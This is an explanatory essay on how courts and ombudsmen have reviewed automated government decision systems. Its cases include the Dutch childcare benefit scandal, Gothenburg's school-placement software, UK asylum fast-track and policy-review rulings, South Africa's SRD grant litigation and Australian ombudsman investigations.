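In ordinary judicial review, one person challenges one decision and usually has to show that it was unlawful. In the Netherlands, a parent who disputed a childcare benefit decision first asked the Tax Authority to reconsider, then appealed to a district court, and finally to the Council of State (Raad van State). *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Council's review of its own record, explains that judges assess a decision as it stood on the day the official made it, so they generally leave out later events. They also keep to the objections the claimant raises, and sometimes have to pass over a flaw that nobody has mentioned.

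A parent who kept her bank statements can prove what she paid a childminder, but she cannot show how the agency's software picked her file. Dutch agencies must give the court every document that relates to the case, and judges may look for further facts themselves, but the design of a risk model hardly seems relevant to whether a parent paid her childminder. Outside investigators later found that the Tax Authority had withheld some documents. The Council says this did not come to light in the appeals it heard, although parents complained that papers they had sent in were missing from their files.

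For each year, families also received separate decisions on the advance, the entitlement, the repayment and the payment plan. They had to challenge each one, because Dutch courts treat an unchallenged decision as lawful. Administrative judges could rule on a demand for repayment but not on how the Tax Authority collected the money, which was a matter for the civil courts. The district courts reported in their own review that most of their judges had not known how collection affected families. In many cases, the Tax Authority had ignored the minimum income that debt collectors must leave a household.

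Many appeals ended without a ruling on the Tax Authority's decision. Judges had to reject some because the parent had not paid the court fee or stated her objections in time. Schuurmans (2021), a Leiden law professor and deputy judge, reports that parents withdrew 21.2% of appeals before the hearing and another 5.1% at or after it. Some may have withdrawn because the Tax Authority gave way. Even so, the figures shocked Schuurmans, because ease of use is a point of pride in Dutch administrative law.

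### The all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch government paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents paid the rest themselves. Afterwards they had to show that they had paid the full cost. The law did not specify what should happen if parents could prove only part of the payment. The Tax Authority decided that these parents were entitled to nothing for that year.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers €8,000 of it, but the parent can prove payments of only €9,810. Under the Tax Authority's reading of the rule, she must repay all €8,000. If she could instead keep 80% of the costs she proved, she would keep €7,848 and repay €152. Critics of the rule often cite a real parent who had to repay thousands of euros because she could not account for €190.

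The early appeals looked very different. In a case from August 2011, the parents could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received. Fraudulent childminding agencies were also exploiting the scheme, sometimes by applying in parents' names. The Council of State accepted the Tax Authority's strict reading with little explanation. One of its reasons was that the legislature had deliberately left out a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules when the result was too harsh. But the Council also advises the government on bills, and its advisory division had warned that an agency handling claims in bulk could not do without such a clause.

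From late 2012 the Council applied the same rule to parents who could prove part of their costs. The Tax Authority argued that if it recovered only the parents' unpaid share, they would have no financial reason to pay it. The argument has some merit, since a parent who was caught would be no worse off than one who had paid. But it justifies a penalty in proportion to the shortfall, not the loss of a whole year's benefit.

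The district court in Rotterdam saw the problem early, began reducing repayments in proportion to the shortfall, and wrote to the Council to explain why. Judges from the Council and the district courts discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014, but the Council kept its position. It never answered the letter or addressed Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, records that the Council consistently overruled lower courts that read the law less strictly. The Council's president later remarked that the lower courts had put up little resistance, which is consistent with Bouwmeester's account if Rotterdam was almost alone.

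From 2016 the Council made exceptions, but it kept the rule for another three years.

| Date | What the Council of State decided |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | Parents who can account for only €1,600 of €60,000 must repay everything |
| December 2012 | The rule also applies when parents cannot prove that they paid their own share |
| June 2016 | The Tax Authority can reclaim at most five years of benefit and must ignore rounding differences |
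| March 2017 | The Tax Authority acted unlawfully when it abruptly stopped payments to parents who used one childminding agency |
| April 2019 | A very small shortfall does not justify reclaiming everything |
| October 2019 | The Tax Authority must weigh the consequences for the parents and keep repayments proportionate |

### Why the change took until October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the Council abandoned the rule in two rulings. One concerned parents who had received €15,937 in each of two years and could not account for about 14% of it in the first year and half of it in the second. The judges read the same provisions of the childcare legislation differently than before, which allowed them to apply the duty of proportionality in general Dutch administrative law.

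The Raad van State review found no single reason for the delay. Judges had debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016, but believed that their own earlier reading of the law left no room for proportionality. Some judges and staff recalled that their colleagues' emphasis on consistency made it hard to voice unease about the result in a particular case.

The judges also had bad information. When they asked how repayment would affect a family, the Tax Authority's representatives always answered that parents could pay according to their means in 24 monthly instalments, and that the Tax Authority would then write off the rest unless the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. This persuaded the judges that the consequences were manageable. But the Tax Authority left some debts out when it calculated what parents could afford, and families on a payment plan still faced forced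 collection. A judge could have tested the answer by asking a few parents what they were living on. The Council now wants its judges to question agencies more sharply about how they will carry out a decision.

Another reason was that the Council had found a way to help individual parents without changing the rule. From 2015 it arranged settlements in about a hundred cases, roughly a tenth of those in which the Tax Authority had cut the benefit to zero. The Council concluded that these settlements were fair to the parents but had kept it from finding a more structural solution. It did not register the settlements or tell the district courts about them, so a district judge could uphold a repayment without knowing that the Council was settling similar cases. In Australia, the Department of Human Services had accepted individual defeats to protect its averaging method. The Dutch judges wanted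 to soften a harsh rule, but their settlements also helped to preserve it.

The March 2017 ruling was also a missed opportunity. The Tax Authority had stopped payments to parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Only a few of them took their cases as far as the Council, after losing at every earlier stage, and the Council ruled in their favour. That August the national ombudsman criticised the Tax Authority's treatment of 232 of these families. The Council suspects that it did not at first see this report as a criticism of its own work because it had ruled for the parents. Inside the Tax Authority, a senior adviser responded to the ruling with a highly critical memo, but her superiors did nothing with it. Officials there had concluded as early as 2013 that reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a tiny shortfall was disproportionate.

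After the Council changed course, the finance minister quickly adopted the new reading, and parliament wrote proportionality and a hardship clause into the law. The Council also gave parents who had lost under the old rule a way to have their cases reconsidered. In 2020 it dealt with only nine childcare benefit cases. Compensating parents has been much slower, and the estimated bill is €14 billion (DutchNews.nl, 2025), roughly four times what the government spent on the benefit in 2019.

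A parliamentary committee blamed the courts as well as the government in December 2020. The Council's president, van Ettekoven (2021), replied that it was highly unusual for such a committee to judge the highest administrative court on a point of law. By November 2021 the Council had accepted the criticism and apologised for not giving parents the protection they were entitled to expect. A later parliamentary inquiry into the government's fraud policy was harsher, concluding that the judiciary had offered no protection (*Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”*, NL Times, 2024). Most legal scholars who have written about the old reading since 2019 think it was wrong, although a minority defend it. The Council says legal scholars had not warned about the problem before October 2019 either.

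### The risk model that parents never mentioned

The scandal is widely known as a story about a biased algorithm. Bouwmeester describes a fraud policy based on a risk-detection algorithm, under which the Tax Authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. The software calculated how likely a parent was to commit fraud and disproportionately flagged those without Dutch nationality, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*

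The model helped determine which families the Tax Authority checked, and the all-or-nothing rule determined how much they had to repay. If the Tax Authority had chosen families at random, the parent in the invented example would still have received a bill for €8,000. A proportionate rule would have reduced her bill to €152, but the checks would still have fallen more heavily on parents with a foreign nationality.

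The Council corrected the rule but never considered the model. According to its review, the use of nationality in risk profiles did not come up on appeal because parents did not complain about it. They had little chance to, because the public did not learn about the biased model until November 2019, a month after the Council corrected the rule.

Even a judge who suspected bias would have had trouble finding it in these appeals, because the files covered only families that the Tax Authority had checked. The Dutch data protection authority later investigated, and it could demand records of families that had not been checked.

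### Parliament and the courts

Bouwmeester distinguishes between courts as "problem-solvers", which put right individual grievances, and as "system-fixers", which monitor the quality of decisions and look for improvements. He finds that the Dutch courts failed in both roles. The Council's rulings even made the system harder to fix, because they confirmed to the Tax Authority that the law required its strict approach.

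Parliament did little better. In 2013, after news that a Bulgarian gang had defrauded the benefits system, it unanimously passed tougher fraud legislation within six months. The Council's advisory division had warned that the bill would weaken claimants' legal certainty and access to justice. In the following years, only a few members took significant action on signs that innocent families were suffering. Ministers routinely refused requests for information, saying they were protecting officials' personal opinions on policy.

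These failures were connected. Judges told the Council's reviewers that the political debate about fraud had influenced how they saw the childcare cases, so pressure from parliament reached the people who were supposed to check the Tax Authority. Parliament and the courts also both relied on the Tax Authority or its ministers for information. Having two overseers protected families less than it might seem to, because both could be misled in the same way.

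Bouwmeester does not claim to fully explain why these checks failed, and his documents cannot show how much sooner the scandal would have ended if either had worked. He credits parliament with helping to uncover it. A few members kept asking questions, and the committee's investigation in 2020 established the scandal's scale. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

### Gothenburg's school places

In 2020 the Swedish city of Gothenburg assigned pupils to schools using software that measured the distance from home in a straight line, not along the route a child would take. A river runs through the city, and hundreds of children got places miles from home, across water and major roads. For example, the software would rank a school on the opposite bank, 900 metres away in a straight line but five kilometres away by the nearest bridge, ahead of a school 1.5 kilometres down the road.

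Any parent could see this error by checking a map. The schools administration told parents they could appeal if they were unhappy with their child's school. But an appeal concerns only one child's placement, and the reviewer can decide whether that child's journey is reasonable without examining how the software measured it.

Some of the harm might not have been visible even to the families it affected. When places are limited, a child whose distance the software understates can take a place from another child who lives within walking distance. The second child's distance may be nearly right, so her appeal would uncover no mistake unless somebody also checked the distances of the children who got in.

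Charlotta Kronblad, a technology researcher and former lawyer, had a 12-year-old son among the affected pupils. She sued the city, challenging the system as well as his placement, and lost. The court expected her to prove that the system was unlawful, although the city held the code and the instructions it had given the software. The city described the software as only a support tool for its officials.

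Kronblad, Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring argue in *When justice is blind to algorithms* that the software became a black box partly because school officials and legal institutions avoided engaging with the harm, which left a fairly simple mistake unexamined. Stockholm School of Economics' *Justice blind to algorithms?* reports that the researchers propose safeguards, including options for legal recourse, to ensure that such decisions respect citizens' rights. Kronblad was a party to the dispute, so the paper is not a detached account, but the city admitted that it had placed children too far away.

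On 19 May 2020 the city began sending new decisions to pupils whose schools were unacceptably far away. It started with 70 children in year 4 and promised to begin on the other years the following week, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020). These children got a nearer school without a court ruling. But the city was looking only for placements that were too far away. Other children would also have had a different school if the software had measured distances properly, and they stayed where it had put them.

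### The case for judging one case at a time

Judges are independent of the agencies they check, which helped some Dutch families. The parents in the March 2017 case had lost their internal reviews, where officials who answered to the Tax Authority had little reason to declare its actions unlawful. The Council ruled that the Tax Authority had acted unlawfully. The Council's later ruling on proportionality also bound the Tax Authority, which had been free to ignore the ombudsman's recommendations.

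Courts also have to give public reasons that others can test. When the Rotterdam judges reduced repayments, they put an alternative reading of the law on record. Anyone can also see how little explanation the Council gave in 2011. In Australia, the first-tier tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's averaging method wrote good reasons, but nobody outside the cases could read them.

The main argument for restraint is that judges know little about how a whole programme works. The Council points out that hundreds of Dutch public bodies make tens of millions of decisions a year, and that a judge does not know better than they do, particularly on technical or political questions. A judge who has seen one family's file is badly placed to redesign a benefit for 656,000 parents, and trying to do so might harm people who were not in court to object.

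The childcare cases support this argument, because the Council's mistake was to generalise too early. It had issued only 22 rulings on the childcare law by the end of 2010. It then accepted a strict all-or-nothing rule in cases where parents could prove almost nothing, and extended it to parents who could prove nearly everything. The Council now recommends that judges decide case by case until they have seen the range of disputes, and that any general rule leave room for a just result in each case. Closer attention to individual families would probably have ended the all-or-nothing rule sooner, although it would not have exposed the bias in the risk model.

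A judge who decides one case at a time can still ask how a decision was made. A judge hearing an appeal about a single school place in Gothenburg could have asked the city how its software measured distance. The answer would have revealed the error without anyone reading the code.

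## Court challenges to a whole system

A system-level challenge targets the rule, the policy or the software, so a win can help people who never went to court. A judge hearing an appeal about one school place in Gothenburg could have exposed the flaw in the software, but the order would have covered only that child.

Claimants can challenge a whole system in several ways, and some claimants combine them. An association can sue over harm to the people it works for. A few affected people can bring a test case against a rule that applies to many others. In a class action, one claim covers everyone in the same position. A claimant can also argue that a system has no valid legal basis, whether or not its results are accurate.

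### Who sues, and who pays

Most people go to court to fix their own problem. Rock and Weeks write in *Getting What You Want From Administrative Law* that Australians who challenge government decisions mostly want an explanation or redress. Those who want to reform the system are often public interest and advocacy groups.

Groups also have a tactical advantage because an agency can't end their case by paying a refund, as it sometimes can with an individual. The Australian Taxation Office, for example, repaid parents' tax refunds before a tribunal could rule. The government can still avoid a judgment by dropping the system. In Britain, an algorithm that set school-leaving exam grades during the pandemic and a Home Office tool that gave visa applicants risk ratings were both dropped before judges could hear the challenges, according to the law firm Linklaters. The challenges ended use of the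 software quickly, but no judge ruled on whether it was lawful, so later claimants had no precedent to cite.

Groups that challenge a whole system in court need money or lawyers who will work for free. When the Refugee Legal Centre, a British charity, challenged a fast-track asylum process in 2004, its lawyers didn't charge. The court found that settling the question was in the public interest, so it made a protective costs order, which limits what a claimant who loses must pay towards the other side's costs (PILA's *R (on the application of the Refugee Legal Centre)*). Class actions for compensation can attract commercial funders, such as the company that received $35 million from the Robodebt settlement. But a challenge to an asylum procedure or a police camera usually doesn't produce a large payout for a funder to share.

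In the United States, public benefits recipients have brought class actions over automated systems in Idaho (*K.W. v. Armstrong*) and Tennessee (*A.M.C. v. Smith*). A class action can cover people who never noticed the error, which matters because few of them would appeal on their own.

A Polish case shows what a challenge to a system's legal basis can achieve. From 2014, employment offices used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile II could get training, apprenticeships and postgraduate study, while people in profile III got no attractive help. The system processed data on about 1.5 million people, and officials kept the questions and the algorithm secret so that nobody could game them. The campaign group Panoptykon obtained the questions through a public information request and published them (Gontarz 2023, *Judicial Review of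 Automated Administrative Decision-making*). Its researchers found cases in which having a disability or being a single mother was enough to put someone in profile III.

In June 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared the regulation on collecting the data unconstitutional. The ruling removed the legal basis for collecting it, but Gontarz still describes discrimination as something someone would have to prove. Poland's ordinary administrative courts can set aside a decision about one person, or refuse to apply a regulation in that person's case, but they cannot strike down the whole system.

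### Systemic unfairness in English law, 2004 to 2015

English courts went further than the Polish ones. The Refugee Legal Centre challenged a pilot scheme in which officials detained asylum applicants, mostly single men, and decided their claims in three days instead of seven. The Centre argued that nobody could prepare a claim properly in that time. It did not need to show that a particular refusal was wrong, because its complaint was about the timetable.

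The Centre lost in *The Refugee Legal Centre, Regina (on the Application of)*. The Court of Appeal found the scheme lawful "so long as it operates flexibly", because it could then run without an "unacceptable risk of unfairness". Later claimants used this risk as a test. If they could show that a procedure was likely to treat too many people unfairly, a court might strike it down for everyone.

The 2004 case did not cover appeals. Under the first fast-track appeal rules, from 2003, refused applicants had their appeal hearing within six days, according to Legal Action Group's *Speed kills*. About 12 years later, in June 2015, another charity, Detention Action, persuaded the High Court to quash the latest version of the rules. The judge found that the rules put appellants at a serious disadvantage because neither they nor their lawyers could prepare properly (BBC's *Fast-track asylum system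 'unlawful', High Court rules*).

Even after a ruling on the whole system, people who had already lost a fast-track appeal had to go back to court individually. In *TN (Vietnam)* in 2021, the Supreme Court considered the 2005 version of the rules, which was also structurally unfair. It accepted that tribunals had heard a significant number of appeals unfairly but refused to set all the decisions aside automatically. Instead, a judge must consider whether the rules made each appeal unfair, as the Helen Bamber Foundation's *Statement on the Supreme Court's judgement in R (TN (Vietnam))* explains.

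### The Supreme Court's narrower test

On 30 July 2021 the Supreme Court abandoned "unacceptable risk" as a separate test of whether a policy is lawful. The barristers Knight and Moffett (2021) described this as overruling a longstanding line of Court of Appeal decisions.

The leading judgment was the UK Supreme Court's *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021). A, a convicted child sex offender, challenged guidance on when police may tell members of the public about someone's past offences. He argued that it should explain more fully when officers must first hear from the person concerned. The judges rejected his claim and returned to the test in *Gillick*, a 1986 case about advice to doctors on contraception for children under 16. A policy is unlawful under that test if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct by those who follow it. A judge compares the policy's instructions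 with what the law requires.

A policy can fail this test in three ways. It can misstate the law in a way that will lead officials to break it. It can come from a body that has a duty to give accurate legal advice and gets it wrong. Or it can purport to describe the law fully but mislead the reader. The court objected that the "unacceptable risk" standard gave judges no way to decide which risks were unacceptable, involved them in the government's work and might require statistical exercises for which they were not well equipped. The court still allowed a claim of unfairness if it was clear at the outset that a policy would lead to unlawful treatment in a "material and identifiable number of cases".

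The difference is clearest in the companion case, *R (BF (Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Sales and Burnett, 2021). BF arrived in Britain in 2014 and said he was 16. Two immigration officers thought he was an adult, and the Home Office detained him for about nine months in all. Social workers later accepted his age. The guidance allowed officers to treat someone without documents as an adult if their appearance and demeanour "very strongly" suggested that they were "significantly" over 18. But paediatricians had warned that estimates of a young person's age can be wrong by up to five years either way.

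The Court of Appeal held that the guidance was unlawful because it created a "real risk of a more than minimal number of children being detained", a risk that better wording could reduce. The Home Office raised the threshold so that officers could treat someone as an adult based on appearance only if the person seemed to be at least 25. The Supreme Court then reversed the ruling. In its view, the Court of Appeal should have compared the law with the guidance, rather than with a prediction of officers' mistakes. The law and the guidance both required officers to distinguish adults from children.

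Suppose officers detain 200 people a year as adults under such guidance, and 20 of them turn out to be children. Under the Court of Appeal's test, those 20 could make the guidance unlawful. Under the Supreme Court's test they would not, and each child would have to bring a separate claim for wrongful detention.

Young (2021), in *Judicial Review of Policies*, defends the change. She argues that if a court strikes down a policy that usually works, nobody knows which earlier decisions still stand, and agencies may stop publishing policies. But she would apply the new test only to guidance on how public bodies use their discretion. A restaurant that follows mistaken government advice on pandemic rules could be fined, and it may have no individual decision to challenge unless a court can review the advice.

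Paul Daly suggests on his blog, Administrative Law Matters, not overstating the importance of the two rulings, because they concerned policies, not legislation or individual decisions. The Supreme Court also did not decide whether a different standard might apply to legislative rules. Many automated systems, including Universal Credit, follow such rules.

### Applying the test to software

Neither ruling concerned software, and the test suits some software flaws better than others. Suppose the housing agency's manual instructs officials to reduce benefits by 30% of all earnings, when the law requires them to ignore the first $100. A judge can see the conflict by comparing the two texts. If the manual is correct and only the program is wrong, the claimant must either first persuade the court to treat the program as a policy or challenge the decisions it produced.

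The test is much less useful against a fraud score that wrongly flags 3% of honest claimants in one group and 9% in another. An instruction to check flagged claims does not contradict benefit law. The fault is visible only in the false alarm rates, which the Supreme Court did not want judges to work out. The claimant would need another argument, such as discrimination or a failure to test the software.

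Software can also make errors more predictable than human judgment does. Suppose the Home Office used software to estimate ages from photographs, and its own tests showed that the software classed 8% of 17-year-olds as adults. Officials would know before anyone arrived that they would detain some children. Under the judgments, a claimant could argue that these children are a "material and identifiable" number of cases, and the government could reply that, as in *BF*, a forecast of mistakes does not make its instructions unlawful.

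### Two arguments that need no statistics

In *Johnson*, the 2020 case about Universal Credit and early paydays, four claimants challenged one coded rule. They could prove the harm from their own payments, as an invented example shows. Suppose a benefit of £1,500 a month falls by 60p for every pound earned above £400. Someone who earns £1,200 a month receives £1,020 in benefit, or £2,040 over two months. If both months' wages arrive in the first month, she receives £300 and then £1,500, a total of £1,800. She loses £240 because she can't use the £400 allowance in the month without wages.

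The Court of Appeal held the arrangement irrational after examining a single rule, and the rest of Universal Credit's design was not in dispute. Other challenges to the benefit may be harder to win. In *Pantellerisco*, the court stressed that designing Universal Credit was extremely complex and involved choices that judges are poorly placed to assess. Alexandra Sinclair, who quotes the passage on AUSPUBLAW, thinks arguments about irrational outcomes will rarely succeed against large digital systems. She sees more promise in arguments about fair process, such as the rights to notice and reasons.

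In *Bridges*, the 2020 case about police facial recognition, a campaigner won partly because the police had not met their duty to check their software for racial bias. He did not have to calculate error rates, which would have required data he did not hold. The ruling made the police, who ran the system, responsible for measuring its bias. But an agency could comply with such a duty by doing a poor check, as the US Board of Veterans' Appeals did when it sampled its own decisions for years without reducing its errors.

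A had argued that the disclosure guidance was too vague to justify interfering with private life. This argument was related to the other finding in *Bridges*, that officers had too much discretion. The UK Supreme Court said the law need only be reasonably predictable and include safeguards against arbitrary decisions. A watchlist to which officers could add almost anyone might still fail that standard.

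### South Africa's online grant

The most ambitious of these challenges concerns South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant. The government launched it in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, and it pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the result of automated checks as final. The software compared applicants' details with government databases and looked for income in their bank accounts. *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money received on behalf of someone else.

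The government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million people. About 16 million received the grant at first, but only 5.6 million did by 2022, a fall that Gaffley attributes to the new application process. People who thought the software was wrong could appeal, but again only online.

In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court. On appeal, they put the databases' error rate at 33% and said that officials rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If the people who appealed were roughly typical, an accurate appeal process would have accepted about a third of their cases, not 1%. A very low success rate on appeal can therefore be a warning sign, just as a very high one can.

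The High Court ruled for the groups in January 2025 and struck down several regulations, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Judge Leonard Twala found that the design of the system had an "ulterior purpose" to exclude people, according to *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026). The court could reach this finding because the groups had challenged the entire application process. An applicant disputing one deposit would have had little reason to raise the purpose of the design.

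The court also ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant progressively and raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living. These orders apply to the future and do not in themselves compensate anyone for months of wrongful refusals.

The government appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the National Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). Paying the present 8 million recipients R370 a month costs about R35.5 billion a year. One judge questioned an online-only process for applicants too poor to own a phone. The court also heard from the Global Center on AI Governance, admitted as a friend of the court, an outsider who offers arguments without being a party. The Center argued that using such technology without safeguards can be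 harmful and discriminatory (Gaertner, in *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*).

The judges had not ruled by 25 November 2026, 22 months after the High Court's judgment. The Department of Social Development has finished work on a permanent basic income policy, but the Treasury insisted that the department wait for the ruling before seeking further approval, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the present grant until March 2028.

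The groups challenged both the faulty checks and how much the state should pay in one case, so applicants whose deposits were wrongly counted as income have had to wait while judges consider the national budget. A court can decide fairly easily whether a loan is income, and correcting that mistake would probably cost much less than R139 billion.

### Getting evidence about a system

Claimants cannot challenge software they know nothing about. The Home Office uses a machine learning model to select couples for investigation as possible sham marriages. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for the criteria, but two tribunals upheld the refusal to release them. Sinclair reports that they are still unknown. She also finds no British court decision in which someone successfully relied on the data protection rights to an explanation of an automated decision or to object to a solely automated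 one. The EU's Court of Justice did not consider the right not to be subject to automated decisions until March 2023 (Biber 2024, in *Between Humans and Machines*).

English judicial review is also a poor setting for technical disputes. Judges normally hear no witnesses and do not order disclosure of documents. They rely on the public body's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts fully. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, predicts that claimants will need to obtain computer code, design documents and expert witnesses within short time limits. If the code is commercially sensitive, a court could let only a few named people see it, as judges do in patent disputes.

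Sales, who co-wrote both of the 2021 judgments, also asks whether a claimant should have to prove that the entire system is flawed, which would be much harder. He notes that bias in an opaque system may be very difficult to detect until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to appear. Finding the pattern requires statistics, which the 2021 judgments discouraged courts from compiling.

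Australia has a further obstacle. Its constitution gives the High Court power to review the acts of an "officer of the Commonwealth", but in *The adequacy of judicial review*, the lawyers Johnson and Harradine (2024) doubt that a computer making fully automated decisions could qualify. No court has settled this.

### How long it took, and who gained

| System | Began | Court ruling | Time taken | What the court found |
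|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track asylum appeals, Britain | 2003 | June 2015 | About 12 years | The rules were structurally unfair |
| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | 2014 | June 2018 | About 4 years | The data collection rules were unconstitutional |
| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | There was no evidence for the debt |
| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa | May 2020 | January 2025 | 4 years 8 months | Several regulations were unconstitutional (under appeal) |

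In three of the four cases, a court ruled between four and five years after the system began. The South African groups waited more than three years before suing, or 15 months counting from the 2022 regulations, and the High Court then took 18 months, so faster courts would have removed only part of the delay.

A favourable ruling does not help everyone affected in the same way. After Deanna Amato's case, the Australian government cancelled other people's Robodebts although the order covered only hers. The Court of Appeal's ruling in *BF* led the Home Office to change its treatment of all undocumented asylum seekers who said they were children, while it was still appealing. In the fast-track cases, new applicants benefited from the end of the rules, but people who had already lost had to apply individually. Rock and Weeks add that even specialists often do not know what happened to people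 after they won in court.

### Should judges review whole systems?

The main argument for wider review is that errors arise when a system is designed. Gontarz explains that officials and programmers make the important choices then, long before the system refuses anyone. A judge who reviews one refusal sees little of those choices. Reviewing the whole system lets a judge examine what goes into it as well as what comes out, which may also make opaque software easier to challenge.

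Wider review would also help people who don't sue. Young thinks individual claims can correct the occasional unlawful result of a lawful policy, but accepts that relying on them would be a problem if the policy deterred people from claiming. Automated decisions create a similar problem even when nothing deters people, because many never learn of the mistake. If one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached a tribunal, individual claims would leave nearly all of the errors uncorrected.

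Sales and Burnett object that Parliament chooses the rules and ministers decide how to run the administration, so a court that required guidance good enough to remove the risk of mistakes would be taking over part of both jobs. A second objection is that judges see only the disputes that claimants bring them. The South African case also shows how quickly a ruling about software can become a ruling about public spending.

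The Supreme Court feared that strict review would discourage agencies from issuing guidance, which is usually optional. This concern applies less to software, because a program that makes decisions always contains a rule. Strict review might still make agencies less willing to publish that rule.

Some scholars would keep courts involved but change their task. Gontarz would have independent experts audit systems before an agency uses them, and judges review the supervisor's decisions. A Canadian thesis, *Judicial Review of Systemic Administrative Injustice*, accepts that courts have institutional weaknesses but points to the "experimentalist" approach of American judges who oversee the reform of public institutions.

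*Bridges* suggests a simpler answer to the objection about expertise. Judges who can't calculate error rates can still require the agency to do so. If a court ordered the housing agency to test its fraud score, the agency itself would have to compare the false alarm rates of 3% and 9%, and later claimants would know to ask for the test results.

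## Ombudsmen

Complaining to an ombudsman is free, whereas suing a government agency usually means someone has to pay a lawyer. The complainant also doesn't need to know which law the agency broke. An ombudsman can criticise conduct that is lawful but unfair, which judges generally can't. But in most countries the office can only recommend a remedy, so its influence depends on whether agencies follow its advice.

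The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees Australia's federal agencies, received 22,720 complaints in 2024–25 and finalised 21,890, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Annual reports of agencies*. In the 2025 calendar year, the office recorded 26,038 complaints (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2026). Of these, 11,834 fell under its main federal role and the rest under separate roles, such as handling complaints about private health insurers.

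### How an investigation works

In Australia, people normally complain to the agency first and go to the Ombudsman if the answer doesn't help. A few questions from the office are often enough to get an explanation or a correction. The Ombudsman can also investigate on his own initiative, in what is called an own-motion investigation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Managing Complaints* explains that these investigations usually look at large programmes and so can help more people than a single complaint.

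The office then gathers evidence in private. The Ombudsman Act 1976 lets it demand documents and answers, including an agency's legal advice, and this evidence can change the scope of the investigation. The current Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, widened one of his 2025 inquiries after his office read the agencies' records (Anderson, in *Targeted Compliance Framework Investigation*).

Before publishing, the Ombudsman sends the agency a draft for comment. In the same inquiry, one agency received the draft on 30 June 2025 and had three weeks to reply. Agencies can use this stage to correct mistakes, but officials can also use it to soften the criticism, as they did with the Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt. The final report gives the Ombudsman's opinion on whether the agency acted unlawfully, unreasonably or unjustly, and recommends what the agency should do. If the agency does nothing, the Ombudsman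 can take the matter to the prime minister and then to Parliament.

Between July 2021 and October 2024 the office received roughly 80,000 complaints and published 15 investigation reports, or about one report for every 5,000 complaints. Most systemic failures will therefore go unexamined unless the office recognises a pattern and chooses to investigate it.

### Who can investigate without a complaint

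The UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman, who covers central government, cannot start an investigation on their own initiative. Under the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967, a member of the public must first complain through a member of Parliament. The office can still investigate a systemic failure if enough people notice it and complain. After thousands of women complained that the government had not properly told them about a rise in their state pension age, the office investigated six complaints as a sample. In March 2024 it recommended compensation of £1,000 to £2,950 for each woman affected, and that December the government refused to pay.

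This method fails when nobody can see the harm, as in the hypothetical fraud check. Even if the UK ombudsman suspected a disparity between groups, it might have no complaint that would justify investigating.

Since 2018, Northern Ireland's ombudsman has been able to investigate on its own initiative, needing only a reasonable suspicion of systemic maladministration. The office used this power to examine PIP, the disability benefit, and found in 2021 that officials and the private assessors had repeatedly failed to use claimants' medical evidence properly. Tribunals had been correcting the same kind of mistake one claimant at a time. Wales gave its ombudsman a similar power in 2019, and the office first used it to examine how councils review homelessness decisions.

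| Ombudsman | Can investigate without a complaint | How people complain | Strongest step available |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliamentary Ombudsman | No | Through a member of Parliament | Report to Parliament |
| Northern Ireland | Yes, since 2018 | Directly | Report to the Assembly |
| Wales | Yes, since 2019 | Directly | Report to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament |
| Australia | Yes | Directly | Report to the prime minister, then Parliament |
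| Netherlands | Yes | Directly | Report to parliament |
| Sweden and Finland | Yes | Directly | Prosecute an official |

The Nordic model is the oldest. Sweden created its parliamentary ombudsman in 1809, and Finland's started work in 1920. Both can inspect agencies without a complaint, and both oversee the courts as well as departments. Their power to prosecute suits cases where an official takes bribes or ignores the law, but it is harder to use when the fault lies in a program that many people wrote and no particular person approved.

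### Mr D's visa

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) shows that a single complaint can expose a fault in a system. Mr D was living in Australia with his family on a bridging visa, which lets people stay while the government considers a longer-term application. The Department of Home Affairs refused him a protection visa, and he appealed to the tribunal, which split the family's case between two of its divisions.

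The first division ruled in his favour and sent his application back to the department to reconsider. Three months later, the second division ruled on his wife's application and noted that it had no jurisdiction over his, because the first had already decided it. The department recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction, but not why. Its software treated this as proof that he had never made a valid appeal, and in October 2023 it cancelled his visa.

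Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's ruling and asked for a new visa. The department told Mr D to apply again and then rejected his application, wrongly stating that he had no valid application still awaiting a decision. It rejected his second application because nobody had revoked the cancellation. When he complained, it answered that nobody could review a decision once it had been made, and that he should stop making fresh complaints. His third application succeeded. By then he had lost more than two months' wages, and his family had no other income.

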